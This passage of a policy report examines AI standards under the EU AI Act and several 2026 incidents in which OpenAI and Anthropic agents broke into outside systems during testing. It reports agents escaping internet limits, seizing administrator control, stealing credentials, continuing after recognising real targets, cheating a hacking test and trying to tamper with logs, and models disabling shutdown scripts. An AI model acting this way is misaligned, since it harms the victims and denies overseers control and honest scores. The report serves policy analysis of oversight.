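Suppose a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request) specified how to test the emergency-call software in the earlier example. A company that passed could show an inspector the results, and an inspector who still had doubts would need evidence that something was wrong. Without the standard, the company has to persuade the inspector that its own choice of tests and limits was "appropriate". Even with a standard in place, a company that dislikes it may still choose its own tests and justify them to the inspector.

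The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law because their legal effect is so strong. In 2024 the court ruled that this gave the public an overriding interest in being able to read them. In the Commission's view, the ruling doesn't cover drafts or the minutes of meetings where experts debate them.

### Five years to the first harmonised standard

The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Two months later CEN and CENELEC said they would miss their August deadline and continue working into 2026.

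In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. As CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains, a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in its public enquiry, when anyone may comment, could skip the final vote, and the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. This could save months, but an error that an expert reported during the enquiry might remain in the published standard.

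The first harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently didn't use the shortcut. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was more than five years after JTC 21 was set up.

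CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by claiming that it "changes everything". According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The call-software company can now show that it has proper procedures for design, testing and documentation, but it still has no harmonised standard for deciding how many cardiac arrests its software may miss.

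Three other important CEN-CENELEC drafts went to public enquiry in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Based on the catalogue's due dates, the cybersecurity draft reached this stage eight months late and the logging draft 15 months late.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
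| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |

The listed dates for the cybersecurity and logging standards are already later than the 2026 target. The European Commission also has to review each standard after publication. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to application. If the logging standard took as long after its listed publication date, it would apply from about 1 September 2027. Companies would then have three months to adapt their products before the first high-risk duties begin.

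### How late standards helped to delay the law

The EU AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and emergency calls, were due to start on 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed a delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

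The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) cite late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for moving the original date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They don't rank these causes, so timely standards alone might not have prevented the delay.

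Even so, late voluntary standards contributed to a 16-month delay in companies' mandatory duties. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the law regulates. There is no evidence that any of them worked slowly on purpose, but this arrangement gives an industry that wants more time a reason not to hurry.

The delay may last longer for some products than for others. Suppose a company first sells a hiring program to a private employer in November 2027. Under the Omnibus, it may keep selling the same program after December without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company with a finished product therefore has a good reason to release it before the deadline.

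The Commission could have relied less on the committee by writing "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance.

None of this work will produce a standard for frontier developers' models, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems. The developers' Code of Practice isn't a substitute, because the Omnibus confirms that following such codes doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

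### Terms, processes, tests and pass marks

When people say that a standard exists, they may mean one that only defines terms, one that describes how a company should organise its work, one that explains how to measure a property, or one that sets the result a product must achieve.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What words mean and how documents relate | JTC 21's draft overview of its own standards |
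| Management process | How an organisation plans, checks and corrects its work | EN 18286; ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Test method | How to measure a property | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a model sorts items into classes |
| Performance | What result is good enough | TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services |

CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* contains no requirements, so a company can't comply with it or breach it. Agreed terms are still useful, because if one laboratory counts an agent's blocked attempt to leave its test environment as an "escape" and another doesn't, their reports can't be compared.

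Only a performance standard defines what is safe enough, and someone still has to check what it measures. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from TC260, the Chinese committee that later wrote the framework on loss of control, requires testers to ask a chatbot at least 1,000 questions and at least 90% of the answers to be acceptable. Unacceptable content includes discrimination, false information and challenges to the political system. A chatbot could therefore pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, even if some were medically dangerous, and a chatbot that poses no danger to its users could fail because of its political answers.

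### What three well-known documents ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that adopts it has to:

- write an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess the risks of its AI work and decide how to treat them;
- assess the effects of its systems on individuals and societies;
- monitor its own performance, audit itself and correct what it finds.

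An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An independent company can then certify the organisation.

The certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system in the part of the business they audited. It doesn't show that any model is accurate, stops when told or has passed a safety test. The organisation chooses its own level of acceptable risk. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, but a developer may release several models in that time.

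Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. Eighteen months later, its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned action in some of the AISI test runs described earlier. Those runs don't show that Anthropic broke the standard, and a customer who took the certificate as a promise about the model would have misunderstood it.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't meet the requirements of Article 17 of the AI Act. It found "foundational differences" over what risk means and what the management system is for. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, so a late product launch can count. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, which a company could neglect while managing risks to its own objectives very well.

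ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work when needed, such as emergency brakes. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not mandatory. It advises engineers to consider how the AI affects safety and whether they have methods to show that the technology is dependable, and it sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that compensate. No known set of methods is enough for Class III.

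TR 5469 also describes how engineers can use AI they don't fully trust by putting a simpler safety system around it. An AI program might steer a factory robot while an ordinary light sensor cuts the power whenever a person comes too close. The engineers then have to prove only that the sensor and the switch work. This method is much harder to apply to an AI agent on the internet, since nobody has a sensor that detects every harmful command.

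The third document is American. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: assign responsibility and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- Map: establish what the system is for and whom it may affect.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat, and respond when something goes wrong.

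Under "Measure" in NIST's framework, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance and doesn't prescribe how to demonstrate these points. A hospital and a toy company can therefore both use the framework, but it doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable.

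### The research before a useful standard

To create a standard test of whether an AI agent stops when its operator tells it to, researchers first have to define stopping. An agent might finish the file it is writing before it halts, which may be sensible, or it might halt at once but leave behind a program that continues the task. If the definition covers only the agent, a product could pass the test even if it leaves such programs running across a hospital's network.

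Researchers then need a test that measures what the definition describes. Sending a stop command during easy tasks may reveal nothing, because an agent is perhaps more likely to resist when it has nearly finished a long task. The laboratory also has to check independently that the agent has stopped, because a test that relies on the agent's own report measures only what the agent reports.

A test must also give the same result when other laboratories run it. Suppose three laboratories give the same agent 400 tasks each and find that it fails to stop in 5%, 6% and 15% of cases. With that many tasks, chance explains a difference of about two percentage points either way, so the third laboratory must have done something different, such as giving the agent more time or access to more tools. Until the laboratories find the cause, a developer could hire the one with the lowest figure.

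The last piece of research, which people most often skip, is showing that the score predicts harm in use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, did this for cars by comparing its crash-test ratings with deaths on the road. Drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating.

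AI researchers have far less data than car safety researchers. Cars of one model stay on the road for a decade and police record fatal crashes, whereas a frontier AI model may be out of date in months and its failures may never be publicly recorded. Casper and Mindermann found that agents do worse on real tasks than on benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that many current tests predict real-world outcomes. Incident reports in a common format would help researchers check whether they do.

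### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected measurement can fail. A model tries to repair 500 real faults from open-source software, and automatic tests check each repair. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after paying software developers to remove unsuitable problems from an older collection. Companies then used it to advertise their models.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of its own set of coding problems. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. They also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

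At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, therefore had bad tests. If those tests rejected every correct repair and the tests for the other 418 problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. A model could score higher by remembering the answers that the bad tests expected. If a legislature had required a score of 85% for software used in hospitals, such a model could have passed while the perfect programmer failed.

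OpenAI's audit has limits. Its auditors chose problems that models failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is a poor way to find lenient ones. Faulty tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the 362 problems they didn't examine. Because of this selection, the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole set. OpenAI also has competing products, so it gains if the industry drops a benchmark on which its rivals do well.

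None of this makes the finding wrong, and the audit was partly against OpenAI's interest because it exposed flaws in the company's earlier screening. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. If a test has legal consequences, an outside body should examine a random sample of its problems, including ones that every model passes, and publish its reasons.

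### What government institutes are doing

Government institutes can do some of this work without a product to sell. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, shared protocols and research on how to secure and identify agents. An agreed way to identify agents would let a hospital check whether a request to its computer system came from a doctor or from a program acting for one.

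CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The result concerns a real weakness, but CAISI is an American agency and was comparing Chinese products with American ones, so a second institute from a neutral country should repeat the test before anyone bases a standard on it.

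Laboratories can repeat each other's tests more easily when they share software. The British institute AISI has offered its evaluation program, Inspect, for free since 2024. Another laboratory can use it to run the same tasks with the same settings, though its results may still differ if the developer changes the model between tests.

The institutes cooperate in a network that ten governments and the European Commission's AI Office helped set up in 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work better, since the members can measure models but have no power to make them safe.

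In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The third exercise covered agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part.

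They used public benchmarks and both open and proprietary models, and focused more on problems with the methods than on the scores. That was the right priority. The exercise was closer to practice for writing a standard than to a draft standard, and because of its focus on methods, nobody can use it to decide which agent is safe to buy.

China was not among the network's founding members, and TC260 works through the Chinese standards system. If China's planned mandatory standard for agent safety and a Western standard defined "shutdown" differently, the same agent could meet one and fail the other. Chinese and Western laboratories could find such differences early and inexpensively by jointly testing one open model.

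### From a test to a prevented injury

If the test of whether an agent stops on command is to prevent an agent from injuring a hospital patient, seven things have to go right.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers build a test that detects agents that don't stop | Some: TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts |
| 2 | Different laboratories get the same result | Missing for this test |
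| 3 | A standards body adopts the test | Missing: EN 18286 is a precedent only for a process standard |
| 4 | A law or a large customer makes the result matter | Good: the EU's presumption of conformity can do this |
| 5 | Developers correct the behaviour and don't merely train agents to pass | Missing |
| 6 | The corrected agent also stops in a real hospital | Missing |
| 7 | Someone notices the fault and sends the command in time | Missing: AISI needed three days to notice its agents' activity in July 2026 |

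If each of the five unproven steps had an 80% chance of success and the other two were certain, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time. The 80% is invented, but the example shows why a good test by itself may not protect many patients.

Some benefits don't depend on completing the whole chain. A hospital could write the test into a purchasing contract as soon as two laboratories agreed on the results, without waiting years for a standards committee. A developer could decide to hold back an agent that failed the test, even if no standard existed. Research on steps 5 and 6 is probably the most worth funding, because a failure there would make the certificate wrong as well as useless.

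### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21. In reply, the European Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. It also argued that writing technical requirements takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those requirements.

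The questionnaire is inconclusive. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. A consultant who works only for a large technology company might describe herself as independent. Counting people also doesn't measure how much time each can give, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting while a charity sends a volunteer to a few.

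To bring some balance to standards-setting, the EU gives grants to the trade union confederation ETUC and to organisations for consumers, the environment and small businesses. The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover work on standards of all kinds. The small-business group also runs the working group that wrote EN 18286. But the Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with long procedures, high costs and a lack of expertise.

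Public officials have less say over the content of the standards than their legal effect would suggest. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers, but they can't vote and don't draft. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after citation. These safeguards are useful against a standard that contradicts the law, but weak against one that satisfies it in the cheapest way for industry.

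On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and clients would be an easy start. It wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and it would let outsiders check the claim about who is in the majority.

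### Fixing the wrong method

A committee can also choose a method before the science is ready. If it had written SWE-bench Verified into a standard in late 2024, it would have needed a replacement about 18 months later, but its ordinary procedure takes three years. Because the law rewarded high scores, companies would have kept training models to do well on a test that rejected correct work.

Delaying a standard also causes problems, because without one each developer picks its own test and buyers can't compare the results. A better approach is to separate the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. The standard could define what counts as stopping, require an outside check and set the format of the report. A public institute could keep the test tasks secret and replace them every few months.

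Under the Commission's own review criteria, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are hard to meet for AI agents today. If the Commission applied them strictly, it might have to reject a standard on robustness and explain to companies that nobody yet knows how to write one. That would be more honest than citing a long list of procedures as proof of robustness.

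Process standards in particular can give false reassurance, as the ISO/IEC 42001 example shows. A company with no policy, no risk register and nobody in charge probably won't build a safe product, and the certificate is decent evidence that a company isn't careless. But it would mislead fewer people if it listed the models an auditor had tested, or stated plainly that there were none.

### A system that nobody can test yet

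Standards could cover what people do around a superintelligent system. Developers could keep logs in a common format and store them where the system can't alter them. They could install a way to cut off the system's computing power that doesn't depend on its cooperation, and test that equipment with today's models. They could also use the same terms when they report incidents. A standards committee can't set a pass mark for superintelligence itself, because it has no examples to measure and the tests it has for weaker systems may not work on a system that recognises them.

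Class III in TR 5469 gives engineers a recognised way to record that no known method can show a technology to be dependable enough for a particular safety use. A standard for frontier models could require an equivalent entry. A developer with no valid test for loss of control would have to write "no valid test" in its report and couldn't substitute an unrelated result, such as a high score in mathematics. A legislature could then decide whether a developer may release a model with that entry, and under what conditions.

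## Did the rules work when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into the systems of an Australian government agency and several other organisations. Nobody had told the agents to attack these victims, so the break-ins are a fair test of rules against unintended harm.

The rules worked poorly. No AI law clearly required either developer to report any of the three incidents below. Public information about them comes mainly from one of the victims, the developers, outside researchers, journalists and the Australian parliament.

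In the three incidents, the agents used methods familiar to human hackers, mainly exploiting software flaws, weak passwords and login details that people had left exposed online.

### The Medicare portal

Early on Friday 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

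It retrieved public and non-public data there, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

Nobody noticed the incident for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs, but the company waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government was also slow to pass on the news, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

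OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had held back because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying staff had treated the breach as a "technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact.

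### Hugging Face

OpenAI had made much the same mistake before the attack on Hugging Face. Its main account of the attack, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), describes warnings dating back to May. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

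On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and told the software's maker about the flaw. They resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code in its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

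Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it published an account and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

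Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat, including by trying to tamper with logs.

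The investigation was detailed but narrow. Greenblatt says OpenAI limited it to 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. Their report therefore can't settle whether the staff on call should have stopped the test on 27 June.

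### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

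The models were playing a hacking game against fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

Anthropic considers the breach by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in all four runs it continued after recognising that the system was real. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to get further in. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

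Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the incidents.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable description of a test with the wrong network settings, but less so of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 acted despite recognizing that it shouldn't. The company that lost its credentials was harmed either way, but the distinction could decide a legal case if the law covers only models that deceive their developer or escape its control.

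### Did any law require a report?

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but the similar laws in New York and Illinois were not. SB 53 requires reports only of deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and deception of the developer that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, so the attack clearly fell outside most of the definition.

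The part about deception is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the test was never meant to elicit the agents' tampering with logs. The lawyer would also have to show that the tampering materially raised the risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which would be difficult because the agents were trying to get a better test score.

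Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so he may not have known about the logs. His statement is an official's view, not a court ruling. No authority has accepted the argument about deception.

The case under SB 53 is weaker for the other two incidents. Mission Local concludes that the law didn't cover Anthropic's incidents either. That seems right, since nobody was injured and the models were mistaken about where they were rather than hiding it from Anthropic. The Medicare breach also injured nobody and, according to OpenAI, exposed only statistics and program files.

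European rules come closer to covering these events. Both developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is uncertain whether the Code applied, more because of where the models and victims were than because of the harm, and the European Commission has not published a decision.

Australia had no AI law that could apply. Its general data-breach scheme requires an organisation that holds personal information to give notice when someone exposes it. Here that duty would have fallen on Services Australia, the victim, but nobody had found any personal information in the data.

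Criminal law didn't fill the gap. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says the agent acted "without breaking any current law", but this is the journalist's wording and can't be a police conclusion, because the police hadn't investigated.

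### Unreleased models and foreign victims

Many safety rules are written for products that a developer finishes and then sells. But most of the agents in these incidents were internal models, or released models with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

SB 53 handles incidents that arise from a developer's internal use of a model better than its record in 2026 suggests. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. California's legislators therefore expected some incidents to start inside a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable because the law doesn't require reports of the kind of harm it did, and that would have been true even if a paying customer had started it.

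It is harder to tell whether the EU's rules applied. The exemption for models still in research and development might cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested lacked the usual filters and is never offered to customers. If the Commission accepted that argument, a developer could exempt a regulated model by removing its safeguards.

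The victim's location matters too. The EU's law defines systemic risk partly by its effect on the European market, so a break-in at an Australian agency may not count, even if the same model could have done the same thing in the EU. California's SB 53 doesn't appear to require that the harm happen in California, but reports under it go to a California office that has no duty to notify the Australian government. Australia could regulate the harm, but it had no authority inside OpenAI's laboratory and depended on being told by email.

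### The deadlines, if they had applied

Suppose that each incident had been reportable everywhere, and that the clock started when the developer demonstrably knew about it.

| Incident | Developer knew by | California, 15 days | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August | 10 September |
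| Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 24 July | 8 August | 27 July | 29 July | 27 July |

OpenAI notified Services Australia two weeks after even the Californian deadline would have passed. In the other two cases, the developers acted quickly enough to meet the deadline in any of these laws.

The comparison makes the laws look better than they are, because they require developers to report to an authority but not to the victim. OpenAI could have filed a perfect confidential report in Sacramento on 13 August and still left the Medicare portal open to other intruders until September. A law meant to limit harm should also require the developer to warn the damaged system's owner.

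Deadlines that run from discovery also don't shorten the longest delay, which is the time before anyone notices an incident. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, and Anthropic's earliest incidents for around three months. A duty to monitor agents while they run might have revealed these incidents sooner. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

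### Official inquiries up to December

Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

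The FTC's usual powers would cover a company that misled its customers about safety, but they are much less suited to a case where an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test no customer knew about.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the attack. Even without a reportable incident, a large developer breaches SB 53 if it ignores its own published framework. The decision on 27 June to keep the test running might be such a breach, depending on what OpenAI had promised, but no authority has said that it was. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

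Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail", in Mission Local's words. Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry in September.

The European Commission has asked both developers for information that may establish whether they were required to report to it. These requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, after all three break-ins.

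Australia has gone furthest. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations and reports plans for a new regulator and a bill in 2027. Under these plans, developers might have to report incidents to the government quickly, maintain security controls during both development and deployment, and let outsiders evaluate their models.

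The recommendations are more tentative than most headlines suggested. One is that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting scheme with deadlines. Another is that officials explore criminal options, including an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" harm by its model. That offence would address a real difficulty, because computer crime usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the portal.

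The proposed remedy is public, but the review's findings about what went wrong have not been published. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach's effect on privacy "minor". When reporters asked whether the breach would have broken the planned law, he didn't answer directly.

### What the developers stopped

The developers halted far more work than any regulator did. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training for models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

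The developers also decided when to restart. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It will resume when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

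### The case that voluntary measures worked

One disclosure led to the next. Hugging Face published its account three days after the attack ended, which helped OpenAI recognise the agents as its own. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, and three more victims either learned about break-ins or had letters about them on the way. OpenAI's search of its own records uncovered the Medicare breach. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

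OpenAI has said that it spends more than $500,000 a day on computing to review possible incidents. Every two days, that comes to about as much as California's maximum penalty for a single violation. A fine can't explain that effort, but fear for its reputation might, as might a sincere wish to know what its models had done. Both motives took effect faster than a legislature could act.

The harm was also limited. Nobody died, nobody has shown that patients' records leaked, and the worst known damage was the kind that human hackers do to companies every week. A defender of SB 53 can fairly say that the law did not apply because it covers catastrophes and none occurred. The Office of Emergency Services made roughly this point when it told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

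### The case that duties were missing or too narrow

Too many trivial reports would be a problem for the office, but the number of organisations that OpenAI notified doesn't suggest this would happen. Two or three people could handle a hundred or so notices over several months. That workload is a small problem compared with the state learning about a mass escape of agents from press releases, as it did.

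Voluntary disclosure also depended on who was looking for incidents. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and that the others' silence did not prove they had none. Meta has since reported incidents of its own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

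According to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a legal duty to report at the Australian hearings and conceded that they now report at their own discretion. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its voluntary actions and that a mandatory one would set "clear expectations". Although companies sometimes welcome rules they expect to shape, the Medicare email is good evidence for what he said, because a competent security team with no rule to follow took four weeks to send it and sent it to the wrong address.

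Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the Hugging Face attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has a stake in defending his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he said this. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and either requirement might have created problems for a developer that kept restarting a leaking test.

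The evidence favours tighter reporting duties. The evidence for tighter detection duties is more mixed, because the records that revealed the Medicare and Anthropic breaches were inside the developers' own systems. A law could require developers to search those records, but only the developers, or auditors with the same access, could do the searching.

A duty to report serious near misses, which none of these laws contains, is the rule most likely to have protected Hugging Face. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of one of its internal services, but no outsider was known to have been harmed. With a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have had the report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. With California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even the faster report would have helped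 only if someone with the power to stop the tests had read it that week.

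## What can a country do that builds no frontier models?

Most governments can't order a frontier developer to change how it trains its models, because the developer has no laboratory, and often no office, in their country. They can still set terms for the people who sell, buy and use AI there. South Africa is a useful case because its government set out what it wanted in an 86-page document, although it withdrew the document after 16 days.

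### What the draft policy promised

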